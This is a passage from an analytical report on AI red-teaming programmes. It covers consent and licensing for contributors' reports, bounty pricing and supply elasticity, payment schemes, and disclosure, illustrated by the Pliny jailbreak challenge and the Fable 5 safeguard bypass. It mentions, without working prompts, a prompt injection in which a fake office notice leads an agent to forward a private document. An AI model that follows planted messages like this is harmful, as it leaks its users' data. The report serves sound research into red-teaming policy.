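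The right covers only personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, and a report under a contributor's name looks rather similar. A note that agents trust office mail almost certainly isn't personal data if nothing links it to the contributor. She could therefore object to the use of her report, and the technique it describes could still remain in use.

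In February 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. The warning isn't a binding rule, and it doesn't clearly apply to HackerOne's 2026 terms, which are dated and link to the earlier version. HackerOne's licence also already allowed it to improve its services. A platform would have a weaker defence if it had promised not to train on the data and then applied a new licence to its whole archive.

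HackerOne also makes contributors confirm that they use the platform for business or for good-faith security work, so it could argue that they aren't consumers. That argument might fail, since the FTC said in 2022 that it would apply the same law to protect gig workers. Either way, the FTC would decide whether to act, not the contributor.

### Checking a promise and undoing a mistake

Since the law leaves so much open, a programme needs to write down what it may do with a report. It should also explain how anyone could check that it keeps to those terms, and what happens if a contributor changes her mind.

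A contributor can't do much checking herself, so an independent auditor needs access to the inventory of training data. Before each training run, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the inventory file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The auditor would later check whether the file still matches its fingerprint. This would expose any changes made after the fingerprint was published, but not data left out from the start.

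Planted phrases can help with that. The auditor writes 1,000 similar nonsense phrases, picks one at random and puts it in a test report. After training, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each phrase. If the report wasn't in the training data, the planted phrase has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Ranking first would therefore be strong evidence that the report was used in training, though a lower rank would prove little. The company would have to give the auditor access to the model's probabilities.

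If a red-teamer withdraws a report after the automated attacker has trained on it, the developer has to retrain the attacker to undo that use. The developer can reduce the retraining needed by storing what the attacker learns from reports in separate add-ons to its parameters. If 1,200 reports were split evenly among 12 add-ons, withdrawing one report would mean retraining one add-on on its remaining 99 reports. The attacker might perform worse, since each add-on learns from fewer examples. Removing an add-on also doesn't change other models that have already trained on attacks it helped generate.

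Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company, over its use of customers' photos for face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with those photos. A contributor can't count on that remedy, but the case shows that a company may have to delete a model even if retraining would be inconvenient.

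### Five ways to write the rule

**No training use.** This is the easiest rule to explain, but for AI systems it can't be absolute. A company often fixes a jailbreak by training the model to resist it, so a complete ban would stop it from repairing the flaw it paid to find. The rule therefore needs an exception for repairs. It should also cover context use, or the company could put the report in the attacker's instructions instead. An auditor can check the training inventory and those instructions. Nothing has to be undone unless the company breaks the rule, in which case the contributor should be able to demand retraining.

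The contributor opts in separately for each report, and the company treats no answer as a refusal. Refusing must not reduce her reward or her chance of an invitation, or the choice isn't free. She keeps a dated receipt, and the auditor checks that every report in the inventory has a matching consent. If she withdraws, the company can easily leave her report out of the next training run, but removing it from existing models requires retraining. The company should explain this on the form before she agrees.

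Opt-in protects reports better than it protects techniques. Suppose three people independently report the same technique, and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to let their report be used for training. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Most such techniques would therefore reach the automated attacker, even though most contributors had refused. A contributor with an unusual technique is much better protected, because nobody else is likely to report it and agree to its use.

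Under **paid opt-in**, the contributor has the same choice, but the company pays her if she agrees. Payment also leaves a better record, since an auditor can match each payment to a report and a training run, and a contributor will notice if she isn't paid. The terms have to specify what she has sold. A licence for one named attacker is easier to check than a licence for "AI development", and it expires when the company retires that attacker. She can't expect to keep the fee if she withdraws halfway through, so she should probably be unable to withdraw consent for that attacker but free to refuse it for the next.

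Under **delayed use**, the company may train on a report only after a fixed period, such as a year from the fix. In the meantime, the contributor can try variations of her technique in other programmes without competing against an attacker that learned it from her. An auditor can check the dates on training files, and a planted phrase would reveal a breach if it turned up early. The contributor can also withdraw during the delay, when there is no training to undo. After that, training on her report is as hard to reverse as any other training. Companies such as Gray Swan, which sells access to fresh attacks, would dislike this option.

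**Defence-only use.** The company may train models and filters to resist the attack, but may not train an automated attacker on it. Many contributors would probably accept this, since most want the flaw fixed. It is the hardest promise to check, because the same company often builds both defences and attackers, and may start a new attacker from a model it has already hardened, as OpenAI did with GPT‑Red. An auditor would have to trace which models every attacker was built from. Undoing a breach is also unrealistic, since no developer will retrain a flagship model to remove one report. Even if the company keeps its promise, a filter could stop the contributor's technique from earning anything.

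For most AI red-teaming programmes, the best default is probably to allow reports to be used for repairs, but to ask for contributors' consent before using them in an automated attacker. A programme with no audit could still adopt this rule, but should admit that contributors have to trust it to comply. The organisers of a contest run only to collect training data should say so on the entry page and let people decide whether to take part.

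### A short clause, tested on one report

A programme could turn that default into a clause like this:

> We may use your report to confirm and fix the flaw, including by training the affected system to resist it. We won't use the report, or any text, scenarios or scores made from it, to train, instruct or grade an automated attacker unless you agree separately for this report. Refusing won't affect your reward or access. If you withdraw your agreement, we'll leave the report out of every training run that starts more than 30 days later. Anyone we share the report with must accept these limits. An independent auditor will check our records every year and publish the result. Later changes to our terms won't apply to this report.

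In the report about the agent that forwards a private document when a message looks like an office notice, the contributor refuses training use and collects her reward. The developer then trains the agent on her message and many variations until it ignores them. The clause allows this, and she presumably wants it.

Next, an engineer pastes the red-teamer's report into an automated attacker's instructions. A promise only not to train on the report would allow it to be used as context in this way, but the clause forbids it. The engineer then rebuilds the red-teamer's test mailbox, deletes the message she wrote and has the attacker practise writing a replacement. The clause forbids this too, because the mailbox is a scenario made from her report.

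The draft forbids a test of the developer's repair that would be in everyone's interest. The engineer wants to ask an automated attacker for 200 office notices in different styles, to check that the agent hasn't merely learned to reject one wording. The clause doesn't allow this because the report would be guiding the attacker. The programme should add: "We may use an automated attacker to test the fix, but won't train any attacker on the results."

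Another problem appears six months later, when the developer builds a new attacker from the repaired model, which has learned from the contributor's report. The clause covers text, scenarios and scores but not models, so the developer would say it had kept its word, and the contributor might feel cheated. Banning this would force the developer to maintain a separate line of models that had never learned from anyone's report, and few developers would agree to that. It is better to disclose this by adding, "We may build later systems, including automated attackers, on the repaired one." Some contributors will dislike this, but they can take it into account before they submit anything.

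Suppose she agreed to training use but withdraws on 1 March. A training run that starts on 20 March may still include her report, but one that starts on 5 April may not. An attacker the developer trained in February stays in service. If another contributor has reported the same trick and agreed to training, the developer can use that person's report even after she withdraws.

A year after reading her report, an engineer might also write in a note that agents tend to trust office mail. The note breaks the clause only if that idea came from the report rather than from general experience. The auditor can find out who opened the report and when, but probably can't establish what the engineer remembered.

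The clause also needs a remedy, because a contributor could hardly prove how much money she lost when an automated attacker learned her technique. The programme could agree in advance to pay her a fixed sum for each report it misuses. That sum should exceed what the company would have paid for her consent, or the company would save money by breaking its promise.

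## Setting pay for findings that will be reused

Contributors who accept a programme's data terms may still leave if they can't earn enough from looking for flaws. Under the financial half of claim 3, automated attackers lower their expected pay. How much this would hurt testing depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in findings for each one per cent change in reward. In two large studies of ordinary bug bounties, the elasticity across all findings is only about 0.1 to 0.2. For the most valuable flaws, it may be well above 1.

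### What Google got for higher rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top rewards in its main bug bounty by about 200 per cent. The maximum for the most sensitive targets rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important targets stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024.

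The table gives their main results. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how imprecise each elasticity is.

| Flaws | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In top-tier targets, where a flaw could have global impact | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
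| In reports that reviewers marked as exceptional | 1.5 | 5.7 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| In two programmes with no increase | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

Google received reports of about 13 more flaws a month after the increase, or 37 per cent more. The evidence that the higher rewards caused this is weak. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 also gave an estimate of 13, but with an interval from about −3 to 29, so there may have been no jump. When Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, the total didn't rise. Google launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in some of the extra reports. In December it offered a large grant to a few top researchers, which drew them away from their normal bug hunting.

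The two programmes that kept their old rewards received 367 flaws from 199 people, and their monthly count rose by 11 per cent. If the main bounty would have grown by that much anyway, its estimated elasticity drops to about 0.15. However, their average reward rose by 76 per cent with no change to their price lists, presumably because people sent in more valuable flaws. If the same thing happened in the main bounty, the true price increase was smaller than it looks and the elasticity was higher.

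The response for valuable flaws is more convincing, and it remained when cloud flaws were excluded. But the sample is tiny, with six flaws reported in top-tier targets in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. Google also redrew the categories in its price table, so relabelling may explain part of the increase. When value is measured by severity instead, the elasticity for high and critical flaws was only 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65).

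The higher rewards didn't attract noticeably more newcomers, but a few of the newcomers were very productive. People who had reported flaws before the increase also found more valuable flaws than they had before. Wang and colleagues suggest that most contributors come across flaws incidentally and will report them for any reasonable sum, while a small group of professionals goes where the pay is best.

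Some of those professionals probably came from other companies' programmes, since no major rival appears to have raised its rewards at the time. If every AI developer raised rewards together, they couldn't all gain by attracting people from each other, so the total supply of findings would respond less than Google's did.

Google's average monthly spending on these rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. Even if the higher rewards brought in all 13 extra flaws, each one cost Google about $11,500. That figure includes the extra money Google paid for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The increase could still be good value if the extra flaws were serious.

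### Lower estimates from HackerOne

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports that programmes on HackerOne received between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme. Such a programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its bounties would have brought in only about half a report more.

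Their estimate for all flaws is close to Google's, but they couldn't separate serious flaws from minor ones, which they believe made their figure too low. HackerOne staff told them that newcomers barely respond to price, while the best hackers, who have other ways to earn money, respond much more. This fits what happened at Google. Ng worked at HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe a small budget is enough, though the warning that the estimate is too low goes against that interest.

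Neither study covers AI red-teaming in particular, and both predate the AI tools that now find many ordinary flaws.

### The contributor's calculation

Expected hourly pay is the reward times the chance of being first with a valid finding, divided by the hours of searching. A contributor who searches for 20 hours with a 25 per cent chance of earning $2,000 can expect $25 an hour.

Suppose an automated attacker now succeeds first in half the cases where the red-teamer would have succeeded. Her chance of earning the reward falls to 12.5 per cent and her expected pay to $12.50 an hour, so the reward must double to $4,000 to restore her pay. If the attacker succeeded first in 80 per cent of those cases, the reward would have to be $10,000, five times the original.

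If the number of findings responds to expected pay with a constant elasticity, halving that pay multiplies the number by 0.5 to the power of the elasticity. Findings fall by 13 per cent at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 50 per cent at an elasticity of 1. If people cut back on every kind of search by the same proportion, testing misses that same share of the flaws that only people would have found.

This calculation relies on several assumptions:

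- People respond to a lower chance of payment as they would to a lower reward. The studies measured only responses to rewards, and a contributor may take months to notice that her chances have changed.
- A pay cut has the same effect in reverse as a rise of the same proportion. Google only raised rewards, and people who leave after a cut may not come back when pay recovers.
- The elasticity stays the same however large the change is.
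- Pay elsewhere doesn't change. If automation lowers pay in every programme, people have less reason to switch, although they can still leave for other work.
- A search takes as long as before. If the attacker removes the easy flaws and the remaining ones take 30 hours to find, pay falls to $8.33 an hour and the reward must triple.

Doubling the reward also makes her income less steady. Over ten searches, her chance of earning nothing rises from 6 per cent to 26 per cent. Someone with savings or a salary might accept that risk, but someone who lives on bounties might not.

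Restoring everyone's pay is expensive if few people would have left. For example, a programme might have bought 100 findings a year at $2,000 each before its automated attacker began reaching half of them first. At an elasticity of 0.2, the programme can keep the old reward and buy about 44 findings from people, or double it and buy 50. The six or seven extra findings cost about $17,500 each. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward buys 25 extra findings at $6,000 each. A programme should therefore concentrate any increase on the flaws that professionals look for.

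A programme can also improve a contributor's chances without raising the reward, by fixing flaws faster. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow fixes produce duplicate reports, because other people can keep finding the same flaw until the company repairs it. Each of those people could waste 20 hours on it. HackerOne reports that its customers now take 62 days on average to fix a flaw, down from 135, but that the backlog of valid reports awaiting a fix grew by 131 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

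Contributors also compete with each other's AI tools. In spring 2026, about two thirds of reports to Wordfence came from people who said they had used AI. If those people find flaws before another contributor does, her expected pay falls, even if no company trains on her reports.

### What contributors earn

HackerOne's payouts averaged about $966 per valid report in the year to June 2026, up from $954 the year before. Pay for AI flaws was rising faster, at least until mid-2025. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) shows that total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339 per cent in a year and the number of reports by 210 per cent, so the average reward per report rose by about 42 per cent.

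These averages leave out unpaid hours, which automation would increase. In the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague said that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26 per cent higher than a year earlier. But she expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings, because programmes have less reason to buy what automated tools can find. In HackerOne's survey, 68 per cent of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. Claim 3 is therefore probably true for people who hunt routine flaws. There is little sign yet that it is true for skilled AI red-teamers, although nobody publishes their hourly pay.

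The money is also concentrated in a few programmes. The 100 largest on HackerOne paid $51 million of the $81 million total in the year to June 2025, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. The others averaged about $16,000 each. Advertised maximums are also a poor guide to what programmes actually pay. The security company Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows security software, but it paid a total of $9,600 for the seven valid reports it received on that product in 2025.

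Prizes in AI red-teaming contests are even more uneven. Gray Swan (2025) divided $171,800 among 161 of the thousands of people who entered a month-long contest in spring 2025, and at least nine out of ten entrants earned nothing. The average winner received $1,067, and the top ten took 31 per cent of the money. The five leading contestants each broke the models in 924 different ways, but their winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, partly because the contest had separate prizes for achievements such as being first to break a particular model. If the highest earner worked 80 hours, she made about $116 an hour.

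According to Gray Swan's listings, its other 2025 contests paid $60,000 for attacks that used images and $20,000 for exposing dangerous reasoning, while a weekly practice arena offered no prize money. A competing contest, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), offered $100,000.

Rewards can also disappear altogether. The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme for open-source software that began in 2013, stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. According to its policy page, AI-assisted research had changed the balance between the number of flaws people found and the number projects could fix. Until then, the first person to report a flaw received 80 per cent of the reward, and the project that fixed it received the other 20 per cent.

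Rewards also depended on the number of sponsors. In an example from the Internet Bug Bounty's older slides, the finder of a critical flaw received $20,000 if the project had 50 sponsors but $4,000 if it had ten. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new reports, and Node.js, one of the projects it had funded, stopped paying bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty still processed the reports it already had, but anyone halfway through a search lost the chance of payment. Other programmes could avoid this by promising to pay the old rewards for, say, 60 days after announcing a cut.

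### Why one payment may be too little

A company usually sets a bounty according to the flaw's severity. If it also trains an automated attacker on the report, it gets a second benefit that the bounty may not cover.

Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterward. Bug bounties partly solve this by posting prices in advance. A contributor hands over her report and trusts the company to pay, since a company that cheats people will get fewer reports. But when she submits it, nobody knows whether her technique will work once or lead to a thousand training examples. By the time its value is clear, the company already has the technique, so she can't use it to bargain for more.

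Arrow also argued that charging for information discourages useful reuse, because using it again costs nothing. If a programme charged its own engineers each time they reused a report, they might test their repairs less thoroughly. This is a reason to limit any reuse payment to cases where a report is used to train automated attackers.

In *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation* (1995), Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer studied inventions that build on earlier ones. Part of an early invention's value appears only in later products, so its inventor may never start unless she receives some of the profit from those products. But whoever develops them also has costs to cover and can't give her all of it.

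Suppose a finding takes $600 worth of a contributor's time. It is worth $500 to the developer for repairing the flaw and another $400 for training an automated attacker, and preparing it for training costs the developer $150. If the developer pays only for the repair, it will offer at most $500 and the contributor won't search, even though the finding is worth $900 in total and costs $750. Any extra payment between $100 and $250 would leave both of them better off. The contributor needs to know about that payment before she starts, because once she has spent the time, she might accept almost any offer.

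One payment can still be enough if programmes compete for skilled people who know that their reports will be reused, because the bounty may already include the value of reuse. Thousands of people took part in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks to the AI labs that sponsored it. The prize money was less than $3 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks. That seems very cheap, but many attacks probably resembled each other, and the contestants also gained practice, publicity and, for the top ten, a faster route to a job interview.

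A programme also can't use these theories to work out how much to pay. The auditor's comparison of two small attackers, one trained with contributors' reports and one without, would give a rough estimate of the reports' value. If 1,000 reports made the attacker $100,000 more valuable, they were worth $100 each on average.

Paying each seller a fair price can still leave contributors worse off as a group. Suppose a contributor accepts $400 to let an automated attacker train on her report, and the attacker then costs 20 other contributors $50 each, or $1,000 in total. She has no reason to consider their losses, and they receive none of her $400.

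### Six ways to pay

The table applies six payment schemes to the 20-hour search, after the automated attacker has cut the contributor's chance of being first to 12.5 per cent. The amounts are invented.

| Scheme | Terms | Average pay per hour | How contributors can game it | How the company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bounty | $2,000 per new finding | $12.50 | Split one flaw into several reports | Falsely claim that it already knew about the flaw |
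| Training supplement | $400 more if an attacker may train on the report | $15 | Send many variants of one attack | Train on a paraphrase and not pay |
| Revenue share | $2,000 plus an average of $800 from later sales | $17.50 | Submit techniques that other people discovered | Bundle the attacker with other products to hide its revenue |
| Retainer | $250 per search plus $2,000 per new finding | $25 | Do very little, or save findings until the contract is up for renewal | Add duties without raising the fee |
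| Hourly pay | $25 an hour | $25 | Work slowly or overstate the hours | Approve fewer hours than the work takes |
| Novelty bonus | $2,000 extra for a finding unlike any the company has | Up to $25 | Disguise a familiar attack | Decide what counts as new after reading the report |

Flat bounties are easy to understand, but a contributor can't check a company's claim that its automated attacker found the flaw first. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the attacker's findings each week, then show an auditor the matching file in a dispute. The company's staff may also cheat. A HackerOne employee read other people's reports and used them to claim bounties elsewhere, according to Tech Newsday's *HackerOne Employee Fired For Using Bug Reports To Claim Bounties*.

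A programme could also pay half the reward to someone who independently finds a flaw that only the automated attacker has found. In the example, this would raise her pay from $12.50 to $18.75 an hour. The second discovery would also help the programme estimate how many flaws remain. The programme should cap these payments, or people will run similar software to collect them.

**Training supplements** are the most direct way to pay for reuse, but $400 restores only a fifth of the $12.50 an hour she lost.

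**Revenue shares** already exist in ordinary security. Detectify, which scans customers' systems for flaws, turns contributors' submissions into automated tests and pays the contributor each time her test finds the flaw at a new customer. It doubled these payments to $200 for a critical flaw, $100 for a high-severity one and $40 for a medium one, and said it would phase out fixed payments (Detectify, 2023). A contributor whose test found a critical flaw at 100 customers would earn $20,000.

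Few people can have earned that much, because Detectify had paid out just over $500,000 in the five years since 2018 and had more than 400 contributors, which averages roughly $250 per person per year. According to Detectify's *How Crowdsource works*, contributors don't need to have discovered the flaw themselves, so the money can go to the first person to submit it rather than the person who found it.

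Detectify can pay this way because each test comes from one submission. An automated attacker trained on thousands of reports combines them, so nobody can say exactly whose report led to a given success. A company could split a share of revenue equally among the reports, but $50,000 across 10,000 reports is only $5 each. Paying is easier when the attacker retrieves notes instead of training on them, since the company can log which ones it retrieved before an attack worked.

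**Retainers** suit experienced people who want a steadier income. Sridhar and Ng describe how Google paid established hackers a large fixed fee for taking part regularly, plus bonuses for results. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on HackerOne, told them he found this attractive. But a retainer may only move a person's effort from one task to another, as Google's grant of December 2024 did.

GitHub (2026) offers its best contributors higher bounties instead of a fixed fee. In its invitation-only programme, it pays from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one, and promises faster replies. Fewer people probably compete to find each flaw, so each participant has a better chance of reporting it first.

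**Hourly pay** protects a contributor from losing income when an automated attacker finds the flaw before she does. Microsoft's *Crowdsourced vs. Traditional Penetration Testing* contrasts bounty hunters, who earn money only for valid flaws, with penetration testers, who earn an hourly fee whatever they find. At $25 an hour, a 20-hour search costs $500. If each search has a 12.5 per cent chance of success, the company pays an average of $4,000 per new finding, the same as under the doubled bounty. But the company now bears the cost of failed searches, and it can spread that risk over hundreds of them. It also has to choose people carefully, because it pays them even if they find nothing.

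**Novelty bonuses** direct people towards flaws that software misses. Gray Swan's prizes for first breaks are a simple version, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) raised the standard of novelty for Firefox bounty reports. The fairest test for an AI programme would be to run its automated attacker on the same target for a fixed time after the report arrives, without showing it the report, and pay the bonus if the attacker misses the flaw. The programme has to publish the rule and the time limit before anyone starts searching.

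### Setting prices from the attacker's misses

A programme that has tested its attacker on hidden human findings can use the results to set rewards. In the invented results earlier, people took 31 to 67 hours to find a flaw the attacker had missed, depending on the kind of flaw.

If the programme pays only for findings that its automated attacker missed and wants people to average $60 an hour, the reward per finding must be about $4,000 for planted text, $2,400 for attacks over several messages and $1,875 for harms that require local or specialist knowledge. Planted text needs the highest reward because the attacker has already found most of those flaws. Unless the remaining ones are unusually dangerous, the programme should stop advertising bounties for planted text and spend the money on the other two categories.

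For unlisted failures the same calculation gives $3,600, but the programme can't write a price list for harms nobody has thought of. It would do better to pay a few people by the hour to explore, with a bonus for anything serious they find.

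## Offering credit, publication and legal protection

Higher rewards only work on a contributor who wants to sell her finding to the programme. She could instead publish it, sell it to someone else, keep it for later or drop it. Credit, publication rights and legal risk all affect that choice, and a programme can often offer better terms on them for less than higher rewards would cost.

### Publishing, selling, keeping or dropping a finding

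If the contributor whose fake office notice made an agent forward a private document decides to publish, she gets attention and perhaps a job offer, but she probably loses the bounty. Publishing also puts pressure on the company. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software company that bears only part of its customers' losses from an attack. In the model, the company releases fixes later than would be best for society, and a publication deadline makes it work faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

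In a recent case that looks similar, the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that companies had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. This is weak evidence, since the firm may have gone public about those five because their fixes were ready.

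People who find software flaws can sometimes sell them to someone other than the developer. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over Android phones. A prompt injection is probably harder to sell, because the developer may soon replace the model. Criminals might still pay for one that gives access to people's email, but selling it to them could make the contributor an accomplice.

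Keeping a finding secret used to be fairly safe. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover only about 6 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as AI models improve. If others had a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw each month, it would have a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of staying secret for six months. Automated attackers therefore give people a reason to report a flaw quickly, but less reason to reveal an unusual technique, which a contributor might reuse in several contests before anyone else thinks of it.

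A contributor can drop a finding with no effort, and no one else will know that she found anything. Dropping it is her most likely choice when the programme excludes that kind of flaw or she fears legal trouble.

Most of the economic research concerns how software companies respond to disclosure rather than how contributors choose. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) still described research on the people in the bounty market and their incentives as limited.

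Ellis and Stevens (2022) take more of the contributors' side in *Bounty Everything*, a report based on more than 40 interviews. They describe bounty hunting as piecework. Hackers are paid per bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies, and lack the job security and access of in-house security staff. Ellis and Stevens argue that a badly designed programme can perpetuate insecure software, because a company can release products quickly and rely on workers without job security to find the bugs.

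In *Report Launch*, a forum post about the report, Stevens describes an industry that "encloses flaws". A bounty often buys the company both the information about a flaw and control over who learns of it. That control may hurt a freelancer more than an employee, who can still point to her job title, because a freelancer who can't talk about her best work has little to show the next client.

### Pliny the Liberator and Anthropic's challenge

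Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker who publishes many of his prompts. *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, introduces him as having turned down Anthropic's jailbreak challenge of February 2025, but he says in the interview that he started it and then refused to continue.

Anthropic had built filters to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. It invited the public to get through eight levels of questions, ideally with a single jailbreak, and at first offered no prize. Pliny says he passed about four levels with a modified version of an old prompt. A fault in the interface then let him resubmit the same output until he reached the end. He explained this publicly and posted a recording. Anthropic fixed the fault and, with Pliny back at the first level, announced that nobody had won yet and invited people to keep trying.

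Pliny gives two reasons for stopping. He wasn't motivated to start over and find Anthropic another universal jailbreak when there was nothing in it for him. He also asked whether Anthropic would open up the dataset it was "farming from the community for free". Anthropic then offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Pliny still stayed out because Anthropic hadn't agreed to release the data. He told Latent Space that he valued advancing the craft of prompting and giving ordinary people better tools. He would accept a delay before the data was released.

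Anthropic wanted to find universal jailbreaks before its filters had to protect more dangerous models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's researchers as worrying that such jailbreaks could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes. This risk is also a plausible reason to keep the data closed, since it contained people's best attempts to get help with chemical weapons.

Pliny later worked with HackAPrompt, which runs AI hacking competitions, on a track named after him. His one condition was that the organisers open the dataset, and he says they did. Open data may have made the difference, but so may the naming of the track, and he also hadn't just lost his progress to a software fault.

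Pliny's refusal shows that money and a chance to compete aren't enough for everyone, but not how many others feel the same way or how much Anthropic lost. By 9 February, participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge and sent about 300,000 messages, according to The Decoder (2025). Anthropic eventually counted four people who had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Pliny might have found a universal jailbreak sooner, or a different one, but the challenge didn't fail without him.

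He is also an unusual contributor. He considers it a waste of time to treat guardrails as a form of safety, and he has a large following because he publishes. His own group, the hacker collective BT6, is more flexible. His colleague John V told Latent Space that the group is "open source up until we can't be," and that it takes access to the newest technology over open data if it has to choose.

Pliny's complaint also differs from the one in the HackerOne dispute, because he doesn't seem to mind developers training on his work. He finds it funny that they have trained on his published prompts so heavily that fragments turn up in models' unrelated answers. A promise not to train on his attacks would therefore have done little to win him over. A contributor who fears automated competition, however, might want that promise and dislike open data.

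### Who gains from open attack data

If a programme releases its attacks, contributors can prove what they did and learn from each other. Researchers outside the large companies can also test their own defences on realistic attacks and check the developers' claims.

Open release also gives the attacks to everyone else. John V says that several AI security start-ups scrape BASI, an open chat community of about 40,000 people that he and Pliny help run, to build their products. A contributor who objects to one platform's automated attacker gains nothing if open release lets ten companies build one. The Unsplash photographers uploaded less after a release of this kind. Open data does at least prevent any one company from having an exclusive advantage.

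The danger that criminals will use a published attack depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. A company can usually patch a fault in code and then publish the details, though people who haven't installed the patch remain exposed. A jailbreak is harder to fix, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The organisers of the 2025 Gray Swan contest chose a cautious compromise and published only about 1 per cent of the successful attacks.

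Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government received a report in June that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July.

The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. After a case like this, a developer's lawyers will probably want more control over who sees a report.

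Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Anthropic gives a public technique the full score on this measure and scores a technique zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for judging danger but not for setting pay, because a programme that tied rewards to the total score could pay contributors less for keeping a technique confidential.

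### Embargoes, redaction, credit and confidentiality

An embargo delays publication until a fixed date. From January 2027, Anthropic will give other organisations 30 days to fix serious flaws it finds in their software and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch. The policy doesn't cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, but it indicates what a company considers reasonable when it reports flaws itself.

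Shorter embargoes protect users if criminals are likely to find the same flaw soon, but they also make some flaws public before a fix exists. HackerOne's customers take 62 days on average to fix a flaw, about twice Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws. Anthropic promises extra time for flaws that are hard to fix, and it had left some serious ones unpublished beyond its old 90-day limit.

Redacted publication describes the flaw but leaves out the material an attacker could copy. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can withhold some of the attack text under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* so that it can later test whether a developer has really fixed the problem. But withholding text prevents other researchers from fully checking the result. Redaction also gives less protection than it used to, because an automated attacker given the idea can generate the wording.

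Crediting contributors by name costs a programme almost nothing. Bug hunters in surveys rank reputation well below money, but credit can matter a great deal to someone looking for a first job. Credit works best when the company also publishes enough for readers to see what the contributor achieved. Some people prefer a pseudonym, so the programme should let each contributor choose.

Confidentiality agreements give the company the most control. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Secrecy is easy to defend for a jailbreak that might help someone make a biological weapon. But the programme offered its full $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion, so someone who came second or spent weeks on a partial success might get no money and be unable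 to show anyone her work. She also couldn't warn another developer that the attack worked on its model.

A programme could reduce these drawbacks by giving every participant a letter that confirms what kind of testing she did and, if she agrees, how well she did. It could also promise to tell other companies about attacks that work on their models.

### What AI companies' policies exclude

Many contributors never get to negotiate an embargo, because the company has no procedure for receiving their report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw. Another 16 per cent accepted reports but paid nothing, and 40 per cent ran a bug bounty. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks.

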